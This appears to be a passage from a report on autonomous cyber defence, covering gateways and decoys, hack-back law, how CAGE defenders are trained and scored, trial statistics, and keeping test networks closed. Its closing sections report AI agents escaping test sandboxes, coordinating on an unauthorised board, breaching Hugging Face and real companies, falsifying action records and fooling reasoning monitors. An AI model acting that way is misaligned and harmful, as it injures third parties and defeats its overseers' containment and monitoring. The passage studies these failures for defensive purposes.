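Blocking outbound connections protects against routes that bypass the gateway. The firewall lets the machine that runs the agent contact only the gateway and the log store. If the agent uses a model hosted by an outside company, it needs one more connection, through a proxy that allows no other destination. A separate program can download lists of malicious addresses and pass them on. The block must also cover name lookups, because software can hide data in the names it looks up.

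The system should also have no port scanners, exploit kits, remote login programs or other tools for reaching third parties. A web browser or a general command line creates the same problem, since either can contact a third party's server.

Permitted tools can still affect outside systems indirectly. A tool that reroutes traffic could send a flood on to another company, and a system with a cloud credential for starting new machines could start one without the outbound block. Inventories also go out of date. Cloud providers reassign addresses, so one that belonged to the company's test server yesterday may belong to another customer today. The gateway should identify machines by an identifier the provider does not reuse.

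A model that works well may never send a forbidden request, so months without an incident are weak evidence that the limit holds. An assessor should test the limit without involving the model, by sending forbidden requests straight to the gateway and trying outbound connections from the agent's machine.

### Decoy networks

A decoy network is a group of fake machines made to look like part of the real network. It is one kind of bounded environment, which is a simulated, copied or decoy network closed off so that nothing inside it can harm real systems. When the defence detects a possible intruder on a file server, it can redirect the intruder's session to a decoy full of invented documents. The intruder wastes time there, and the defenders can learn the intruder's methods from the commands used.

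The intruder may also take over the decoy and use it to attack somebody else. The attack would come from the organisation's machine, and the victim would see the organisation's address. Blocking every outbound connection prevents this but may give the decoy away, because intruders often try to download more tools soon after they get in.

A common compromise is a simulated internet, in which fake web and mail servers answer the intruder's requests. Researchers who want to watch the intruder contact their real servers can let a few slow connections through a filter that drops known attacks, outgoing email and floods. The filter has to run on a separate machine, because the intruder may gain full control of the decoy, and connections should close if the filter fails. The filter will still miss attacks it has no pattern for, so an organisation that only wants to detect and delay intruders should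 allow no real outbound connections.

The decoy must be equally closed off from the real network, with no shared passwords and no route back. Redirecting the wrong session can also do harm. If the defence mistakes the approved migration script for an intruder and sends it to the decoy, the script will copy a department's documents onto a machine that somebody will later wipe. The defence should keep everything written to a decoy until a person has reviewed it.

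A newer kind of decoy file contains instructions aimed at an attacking language-model agent, and some of these instructions may go beyond defence. If they send the agent in circles through fake folders, the effect stays inside the decoy. If they get the agent to run a command that opens its operator's computer to the defender, the result is much the same as breaking into that computer, even though the defender never connected to it first. A cautious organisation will treat instructions that open the operator's computer as outside the defensive limit.

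### The law in late 2026

US law gives companies wide freedom to act inside their own networks but very little outside them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or intentionally damage one, with no exception for victims who strike back. The Act applies to both companies and individuals, as Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* notes. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*, US law has traditionally barred companies from flooding an attacker's servers, planting retaliatory malware and secretly entering an attacker's systems.

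The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes close to defining the defensive-only limit. It allows companies to use "defensive measures" on their own systems and on those of others who consent in writing, but excludes measures that destroy, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to anyone else's system. The Act has depended on short extensions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that the latest expires in December 2026 and that 35 industry groups want Congress to extend the Act's liability protection for companies that share attack data.

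The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026, promises agentic AI that can "securely scale network defense and disruption" and AI tools to divert and deceive attackers. Decoys can divert and deceive attackers inside the defender's own network, but "disruption" is more ambiguous. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets it as including offensive action by autonomous agents. The strategy also offers companies incentives to disrupt adversary networks, though it cannot change criminal statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine thought these incentives might only mean more cooperation of the kind that already brings down botnets.

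The government went further five months later, when President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted US companies can spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy their systems. His order was a White House memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Two directors, one from each department, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company finds that it has exceeded its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.

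The programme has to comply with section 1030, which exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The White House memorandum describes the companies' work in nearly the same words, so the programme apparently rests on that exemption. The public text contains no grant of immunity, although Mondaq describes the result as immunity from federal prosecution. *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) summarises a panel at which Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said that the memorandum creates no new legal powers and that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions without using discretion of their own. That condition is a problem for adaptive software, which is designed to choose its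 own next action.

The departments had until 11 October to write the operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still recruiting leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. For now, a company outside the programme has the same rights as before. The FBI's strategy of September 2026 provides for court-authorised disruption tools and for agentic AI subject to human review and legal controls, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*.

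Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access to a computer is an offence, and deliberately or recklessly impairing one is a more serious offence. The Act gives victims no right to strike back. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, but this would not cover a company that disables an attacker's server. Police and intelligence agencies can interfere with computers under a warrant.

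Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence legislation in May 2025, which is due to take effect in stages by 2027. It lets designated police officers, and in serious cases the Self-Defence Forces, enter and neutralise servers used in attacks, including servers abroad. They need prior approval from an independent commission, except in emergencies, when they must notify it afterwards. The American directors, by contrast, belong to the departments whose operations they approve. Japan's law gives private companies no comparable power.

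The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but its 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An organisation therefore can't rely on it as the oversight rule for a military network defence.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool that only defends a power company's network therefore does not require human oversight as a safety component, though recitals guide interpretation and are not binding as articles are. The tool could still be high-risk on other grounds, for instance if the company also uses it to evaluate employees' behaviour.

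### The dispute over private counterattack

Businesses, scholars and politicians have long argued over the ban on striking back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that private companies hold most of the world's online infrastructure, but the law limits the tools they can use to defend it. The White House argues that companies would add speed, scale and capacity to the government's efforts.

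Homeland Security Newswire's *Worth a Try* makes the more modest case that a few vetted companies under government control should try to disrupt ransomware gangs, which often have sanctuary in Russia, Iran or China and do not fear prosecution. The article calls this long-term disruption, distinguishes it from hacking back, and treats the risk of escalation as the least of the concerns. It concedes that attacks became more frequent and more severe over eight years of offensive operations by US Cyber Command. That record weakens the case for more offence, though nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without those operations.

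Jason Kikta, another speaker on the Institute for Security and Technology panel, doubted that companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. Mistakes are more likely because the memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. When intelligence is limited, a company could mistake a state's hackers for criminals and attack them, and the state might retaliate.

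Nick Leiserson of the Institute pointed out that private companies are supposed to make operations faster, but officials have to check that each operation will not spoil another agency's investigation, and these checks use up the time saved.

The companies have no protection against civil claims for collateral damage, and a criminal trial could expose their tools and staff, as Mondaq notes. Engadget adds that the memorandum does not address what happens if a foreign country charges a company's employees. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research warned in Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* against taking data that companies share for defence and using it to disrupt or destroy other systems. If companies responded by sharing less data, ordinary defence would also suffer.

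A week after the memorandum, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* judged that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the effort succeeded. The programme has no public results yet, so it is unclear whether it will reduce crime.

Even a successful programme would be little reason to let an adaptive defence counterattack without human approval. Ransomware already running on the file server can usually continue without the attacker's server, so disabling the attacker's server would not save the remaining files, but isolating the file server would. If documents are being stolen, blocking the foreign address on the defender's own network stops the theft. In the expected-loss calculation, *W* counts only damage that the action would prevent, so for a counterattack it is often close to zero, and waiting for approval adds little to the expected loss.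 Denial-of-service floods are harder to stop from inside the network, but internet providers can filter them on their own equipment.

### What the limit does not solve

A defensive-only limit restricts where a system acts but does not limit the harm it can do there. Lohn and colleagues' report for CSET gives the example of an agent that has to keep malware off every system and does so by shutting them all down. The agent would be acting only inside the network, but in a hospital the shutdown could do more harm than the attack.

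Actions inside one network can also affect others. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe how isolating a substation or rerouting its traffic may disrupt neighbouring grids, possibly in another country. An organisation whose network connects to others should list the neighbours each action could affect, and require approval, or prior agreement with those neighbours, where the effect could be serious.

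Training a learned defensive policy may create a different danger, because the policy needs an attacker to train against. The attackers in simple simulations may be too weak to prepare it for real ones. The organisers of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for defensive agents, wrote attackers that followed a fixed plan. CSET warned that more realistic training might need intelligent attackers, which could do serious harm if somebody stole or leaked them. The report recommended research into which defences need an offensive agent, and limits on what those agents can do. A team that trains against one should delete it afterwards or guard it as carefully as working malware.

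That advice dates from 2023 and mainly concerns agents trained specially for the task. General language models have since acquired offensive skills. Just Security cites the security firm Irregular, which found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 but solved 60% by late autumn. A company that buys such a model to defend its file server therefore cannot assume that it lacks the skills to attack, which strengthens the case for enforcing the limit through gateways and firewalls.

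Model developers can restrict what their models will do, but defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. For example, an administrator may need to check that a patch on a file server works by running the exploit it is supposed to stop. A filter that checks only her request cannot easily distinguish her from an intruder.

Restrictions do not reliably stop determined attackers either. According to Just Security, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards of its Claude Code tool and used it against about thirty targets, automating 80 to 90% of the operation. The restrictions still had some value, because attackers who use a company's hosted model risk being noticed, as this group was. Restrictions hinder defenders more reliably, because honest administrators don't try to get round a refusal.

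Developers can reduce that burden by giving verified defenders fuller access. Large security companies can prove who they are fairly easily. Regional utilities, healthcare providers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software have less time for applications and checks, and Just Security describes them as already struggling to keep up with good practice. If access depends on passing these checks, some of the defenders who most need help will go without it.

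A team that builds a defence on a restricted model also has to find out what the model will refuse to do. If it will not analyse a ransomware sample, for example, the team should learn this before an attack and have another tool ready. If the model refuses during an incident, the system should take a small containment action and refer the matter to a person.

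## Training and testing in simulated and copied networks

A gateway can keep an adaptive system inside its envelope, but it doesn't improve the system's choices there. To judge those choices, people have to watch the system respond to attacks, and its early mistakes should happen where they do no harm. A team can test the system in five settings, each closer to live operation than the last.

| Setting | What it can show | Condition for moving on |
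|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulation, where the network exists only as variables in a program | Whether the defender has learned anything useful, over thousands of attacks | It beats both doing nothing and a simple playbook by more than the sampling error, including against attackers it did not train with |
| Emulation, with real operating systems and software on virtual machines | Whether its commands work, and how it copes with realistic alerts | Attacks make less progress, ordinary services keep running, and the total loss is lower than with no defence |
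| A copy of the organisation's own network | What its actions do to this organisation's accounts and programs | It leaves replayed migrations and backups alone, and staff can undo every permitted action within the time limit |
| Shadow mode, where it receives live data but only records what it would have done | How often it would act wrongly on real users' activity | Reviewers find no harmful proposal in a number of independent cases fixed beforehand, and it detects staged attacks |
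| Limited live use, on a few machines with reversible actions | How it responds to the effects of its own actions | Live actions meet the same standard, and every attempt by staff to stop or undo one works |

The organisation should set numerical thresholds for these conditions before testing starts, because it may be tempted to accept a disappointing result once it has paid for the system. If the defender fails, the team should return it to the cheapest test environment that reproduces the fault. For example, if it isolates the file server during a practice migration, the team can add migrations to the simulation and retrain it there.

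Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence that one could work comes from simulators and small emulated networks.

### How a defender is trained

Much of this research uses CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. TTCP, the defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, runs these challenges. Its *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first challenge to August 2021 and the next two to 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two concerned a small company network and the third a network of drones. CAGE 4 followed in 2024 with a larger network and several defenders that have to cooperate. Its organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues,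 wanted to find out whether such teams could defend a network robustly and at scale (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes a set-up in which five defending agents share a network. Four of them each guard one subnet of up to 16 machines, and the fifth guards three subnets. The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases, and the most important part of the network changes from phase to phase.

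Each agent observes only its own part of the network. For every machine there, it receives two yes-or-no values, one indicating a malicious process and the other a malicious connection, and either can be wrong. It also knows the current phase and which subnets it has blocked or should block. Agents can exchange short messages with each other.

The agent can examine a machine (which takes two steps), remove malicious software (three), restore the machine to a clean state (five) or set up a decoy (two). It can also block or allow traffic between zones. The agent loses points when simulated users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action.

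CAGE 2 used a simpler reward, which Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write out for each step:

*r* = −0.1(*H* − 1) − *S* − *B* − 10*I*

Here *H* is the number of ordinary machines the attacker controls and *S* is the number of servers. *B* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *I* is 1 if the attacker carries out a damaging action. With three compromised machines, one of them a server, and one restoration, the defender loses 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. One restoration therefore loses as many points as leaving an extra ordinary machine under the attacker's control for ten steps. This weighting reflects a judgement about how much downtime matters, and the people who will supervise the system should check it before training, because it will not be visible in the trained policy.

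The attacker in CAGE 4 is a script that picks its moves at random using a fixed table of probabilities. When it fully controls a machine and has not yet explored the surrounding subnet, it explores half the time and does damage the other half. Dudman and Bull trained their defender against it for about a million steps, or 2,000 episodes.

### What a CAGE 4 score measures

Dudman and Bull recorded an average score per episode of −6,650 with no defence, −5,150 with random actions and −2,825 with a standard learning algorithm. That algorithm's inputs and outputs have one slot for each machine, so the team would have to retrain it whenever the network grew. Their design takes a graph of the network as input, and the graph can be any size. They trained a single policy and used copies of it in all five places, which raised the score to −2,048. This policy acted 6 to 7% of the time, compared with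 about a third for the standard algorithm, so a human supervisor would have had far fewer actions to follow.

Other teams have scored much higher. The published scores for KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two defenders with public code, are −193.68 and −129.53, and later papers use both as baselines. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first to put language-model agents and learned agents on the same CAGE 4 team.

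Rice and colleagues reproduced both published scores and then changed the attacker. The new attacker has the same actions available as the original, but it takes control of machines faster, returns to machines it already holds and spends more of its time doing damage. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843, about six times the original loss in each case. A good CAGE 4 score is therefore evidence of how well a defence performs against one particular attacker.

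The scores are also less precise than they look. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points that separated first and second place on the competition's leaderboard. Retraining adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its code, the results ranged from −190 to −317. An organisation that retrains a defender therefore can't assume the new one performs as well as the one it tested.

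Their most useful finding for human oversight came from a scripted supervisor that could see every compromised machine and ordered the agents to restore them. If an agent is still busy with its previous action, CybORG discards the order without an error message. Against the harsher attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until each agent was free, about 99% took effect, and the scores improved by 173 and 316 points per episode.

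Before they noticed this, Rice and colleagues had concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct than KEEP. The harsher attacker caused extra losses for both, and the supervisor had recovered 14% of H-MARL's and 49% of KEEP's. With properly timed orders, it recovered 67% and 59%. The supervisor was a program with perfect information, so these figures do not predict what a person would achieve. Still, any test of human control should record whether someone sent each command and whether it ran.

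### Why results change outside the simulator

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network's activity into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Using real software narrows only the virtualisation gap. Even a perfect copy of the file server won't help a defender that receives two yes-or-no values per machine, neither of which shows tonight's migration.

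Each part of a simulation can mislead a learning system. If there are no realistic users, the defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop everyone's work. If the simulated attackers are predictable, the defender learns to beat predictable attackers. It may also exploit quirks of the simulator that no real network shares. The simulator may also offer too few actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG lacks the range of actions a human operator would have.

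Few studies have measured the gap so far. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which success rates fell as low as 66% when policies moved from simulation to emulation. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents between platforms without retraining them. The agents lost no performance when the platforms were closely matched, but in a harder case their win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. Defending agents might lose more or less than these attacking agents did.

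In the most informative test, reported in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) put defenders trained in simulation on a network of 37 virtual machines. They ran automated attacks for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other subnets. Its loss combined the value of what the attacker reached with the value of the services the defender had disabled. Five people with experience reading logs did the same job with the same two actions.

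| Defender, with simulated employees at work | Average loss against an attacker heading for the payroll server | Average loss against an attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned policy trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

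Against the attacker heading for the payroll server, every automated defender did worse than no defence. This was partly because the scoring penalised downtime heavily and this attacker took few valuable machines. But false alarms caused much of the loss. Without the simulated employees, the ordinary learned policy lost 6,307 against this attacker, less than half what it lost with them.

Training with false alerts helped a great deal. The training used an error rate of 1%, but Nyberg and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3.3% with employees at work. A more realistic rate might have helped further. The human operators did best overall because they ignored most false alarms, though five people are a small sample. Removing a few machines made no significant difference to any of the defenders, which is encouraging for networks that change.

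Emulation can also test changes that a language model proposes. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) had a team of language-model agents write new configurations for firewalls, routers and other machines after an attack. The researchers then repeated the attack on emulated devices running the manufacturers' own software. A change passed if the attack completed a smaller share of its steps and the compromised machine could still reach another internal machine and a website. Of 583 proposed changes, 46.7% passed, compared with 10.7% when a single agent did all the work.

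About 12% of the team's changes broke one of the two connections, which shows why a test should check ordinary services as well as the attack. Two connections are a minimal check, however. A change could pass even if it stopped the migration script or blocked only one unimportant step of the attack. An organisation should add its own essential services to the list and require each change to reduce damage by a set amount. Frydman and colleagues leave it to people to deploy the changes on a live network.

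### From a copy to live use

A copy of the organisation's own network can expose dependencies that a generic emulation lacks. The team can copy the file server, its accounts and the migration script, then replay last quarter's approved migrations and backups while the defence runs. Such a copy is hard to build. Frydman and colleagues assume that the organisation already has one, and describe generating it automatically as an open problem. Their emulation also leaves out heavy traffic and the changes that accumulate on a working network. Copies also need to be isolated, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026.

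No copy of a network reproduces everything that real employees do, so shadow mode tests the system on live alerts and records the action it would have taken. Reviewers later compare that action with what actually happened. They should decide what happened before they see the system's proposal, or they may agree with it by default.

Shadow mode cannot show how an incident would unfold if the system acted, because its proposed actions are never carried out. If the system proposes freezing an account that is renaming files, the account stays active and the renaming continues. Every later proposal in that incident is then based on a network where the freeze never happened, so only the first proposal fairly shows what the system would do. Real attacks may also be rare, and a month with few of them tests for false alarms but provides little evidence about missed attacks. The team should therefore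 stage some attacks of its own.

Dudman and Bull similarly recommend that their defender next be tested as an adviser to human operators on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system. This test would also show how people respond to its suggestions.

Limited live use should begin on a few laptops, during working hours and with an analyst watching. Staff should practise stopping and reversing real actions at this stage. The team can then widen the envelope along one of its four dimensions at a time, which makes it easier to see which change caused a problem.

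### Adjusting a trained defender to human priorities

A defender may pass its tests and still have the wrong priorities. A hospital might care most about keeping patient records confidential during one attack and keeping its systems available during the next. Retraining for each case takes too long, so Mujtaba and colleagues adjust the trained policy while it runs, a method known as policy shaping.

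They combine two policies. The original policy, π<sub>RL</sub>, gives each action a probability based on what earned rewards in training. A preference policy, π<sub>align</sub>, favours actions that protect a chosen property: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data) or availability. The combined policy is

π = (1 − α)π<sub>RL</sub> + απ<sub>align</sub>

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that an operator can set. If the original policy gives a 10% chance of restoring the database server and the preference policy gives 60%, setting α to 0.5 makes the chance 35%. In the adaptive version, α is normally 0 and switches to 1 when the defender sees that an attacker has hit one of the protected servers.

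Mujtaba and colleagues tested this in a modified CAGE 2 network. Its ordinary score leaves out three important servers, so the original policy was not rewarded for defending them. These are the results for confidentiality on the smallest network, which has 16 machines.

| Defender | Share of steps with a preferred action | Ordinary score | Weighted loss on the important servers |
|---|---|---|---|
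| Only watches | 0 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Original policy | 0 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Preference policy alone (α = 1) | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for preferred actions | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |

The adaptive version halved the loss on the important servers with moderate harm elsewhere, but it was hardly better than the equal mix. Always following the preference did more harm to the rest of the network than no active defence. Retraining gave the best balance at this size but worked less well on larger networks. With 46 machines, the retrained defender took preferred actions in 55% of steps for confidentiality and only 6% for availability, while the adaptive version stayed at 51% for both.

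A steady share of preferred actions does not guarantee a good outcome. When the adaptive defender protected availability on the 46-machine network, it reduced the loss on the important servers to 0.08, but its ordinary score was −11,206, worse than the −8,343 of a defender that only watched. An operator who looked only at the preferred actions would miss the worse score.

The researchers chose fixed scores to represent human preferences in these experiments and left learning from human feedback to future work. The adaptive version also reacts only after an attacker has hit a protected server. The formula for the preference policy gives every action some probability, so it can discourage a harmful action but cannot forbid it. The organisation therefore still needs an envelope, and it should test every setting of α that operators may use.

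### How many trials are enough

Suppose a team runs 300 independent trials and sees no harmful action. If the true chance of harm in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore supports a harm rate of no more than about 1%. A system that takes 200 actions a week will take 10,000 in about a year, and at a 1% rate about 100 of them would be harmful. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials without harm are too few to show that.

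The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of harmless trials. The team would need about 30,000 harmless trials to lower it to one in 10,000. If one of the 300 trials is harmful, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 trials in total, with no further harm, to bring it back to 1%.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the action. Wrongly isolating a laptop 100 times would cost $50,000 at the $500 per mistake assumed earlier, while wrongly freezing every account 100 times would cost $500 million at $5 million per mistake. The team should therefore count trials separately for each kind of action and keep human approval for serious actions that it cannot test often enough.

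The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred actions during one simulated attack are closer to one trial than to 300. Software can cause the same problem without testers noticing. Rice and colleagues found that when KEEP's script for running tests in parallel is split between 12 processes, it produces at most 12 different episodes, however many it runs. If those 12 were the only independent trials, a test with no failures would give an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

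Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence. A defender with a true harm rate of 1% passes a 300-trial test by luck about 5% of the time. If a team tests 14 such defenders, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. The final test should use cases that nobody used during development, and a defender that fails should be retested on new cases.

### Adaptive attackers, continued learning and retesting

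The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. This assumption fails if an attacker can trigger false alarms on purpose, as with the 500 harmless renames, because the attacker then controls how often the harm occurs. Although the attackers in the CAGE 4 audit did not study the defence, a different set of probabilities multiplied the losses by six. Frydman and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who change their plans in response to a new defence.

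Testers therefore need to combine random trials with a deliberate search for failures, by skilled people or by a program that learns to beat the defence. The search produces a list of faults to fix, but it cannot measure how often the defence fails, because the searchers do not pick cases at random.

A defender that keeps learning after deployment also breaks the assumption, because after its next update it no longer runs the policy tested in the 300 trials. An intruder may also influence what it learns, for instance by renaming a few more files each week until mass renaming looks normal. It is safer to freeze the policy, train a new version separately and run the tests on that version before it replaces the old one.

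The team should retest the system after any change to the policy, the underlying model, its instructions, its reward or α. It should also retest when the system gets a new tool or a wider envelope, or when the programs that produce the alerts change, because the system will then act on different evidence. Retesting is also needed if the network grows beyond the sizes tested or a new attack technique appears. During live use, the team should also retest after any harmful action or near miss, or if staff start to override the system more often than they did in the trials.

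Where retesting starts depends on what changed. A new policy should go back to simulation, while a new set of alert rules may need only the copied network and a period in shadow mode. A company that rents a language model should have a contract that stops the supplier from replacing the model without notice. Some changes, such as urgent security updates, can't wait for a full test, even though they can be faulty. The system can then drop to advisory mode until the tests are finished.

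## Keeping a test environment closed

Tests on a copied network are safe only while the software under test cannot reach anything outside that network. In 2026, AI agents reached real organisations' systems from test environments at several companies. Most of those tests measured how well a model could attack and did not evaluate defensive products. The incidents still matter to a team that trains a defence against a live attacker, because the team has to keep that attacker contained.

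### What the environment must guarantee

A closed environment has to provide four guarantees, and the team should check each one before the first run and after every change to the network.

| Guarantee | How to provide it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No route to outside systems | Two separate barriers that software inside cannot alter | Try to connect outwards from every machine, including those that supply software or store results |
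| No real credentials | Passwords and keys made for a single run | Search the copied machines for live passwords and keys |
| Independent monitoring | A record of connections and commands, kept outside the environment | Stage a forbidden connection and time the alert |
| A halt that does not depend on the system under test | A switch outside the environment that cuts the network and stops the machines | Stop a run without warning while the agents are busy |

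Closing every route out of a test network is hard because some connections are indirect. A copied file server, for example, needs software updates, and the machine that supplies them may be able to contact the internet. After its own incident, OpenAI concluded in a technical report that removing direct internet access had not been enough. It now puts one barrier around each sandbox (an isolated virtual computer in which an agent works) and another around the wider network.

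A copy of a live server also contains working credentials, for example in the script that starts the nightly backup. If the barrier around the test environment failed, an attacking agent could use them to enter the real backup system.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

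About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they say these tools are often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

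Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on its own network. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI (2026) made its part public a day later.

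Staff had seen earlier warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders repaired the service and tests resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

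Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warning signs. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. A rule to stop work after any unauthorised contact with an outside system would have required a halt in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

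On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research environment's outbound access, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model that had done most of the damage. In August it paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, in which software examines the agents' written reasoning and actions. The monitors already existed but had not been running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, and a different kind of incident may be harder to spot.

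Some agents tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings may concern different records. A team can avoid the problem by recording network connections on a machine the agents cannot reach.

### An open connection at a contractor

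OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by Irregular, the security firm whose measurements of attacking skill appeared earlier. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

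In one incident, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it could initially reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

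Spot checks would probably have missed the first three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of those six. An automatic monitor should therefore check every outbound connection.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After further study, it withdrew that account and now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

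One model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. In a simulation of the software-package incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not apply to real systems, but they are far too high for a team to rely on the agent to notice an open connection and stop.

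A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the software-package incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A plain record of network connections also helps because nothing the agent writes can change where a connection went.

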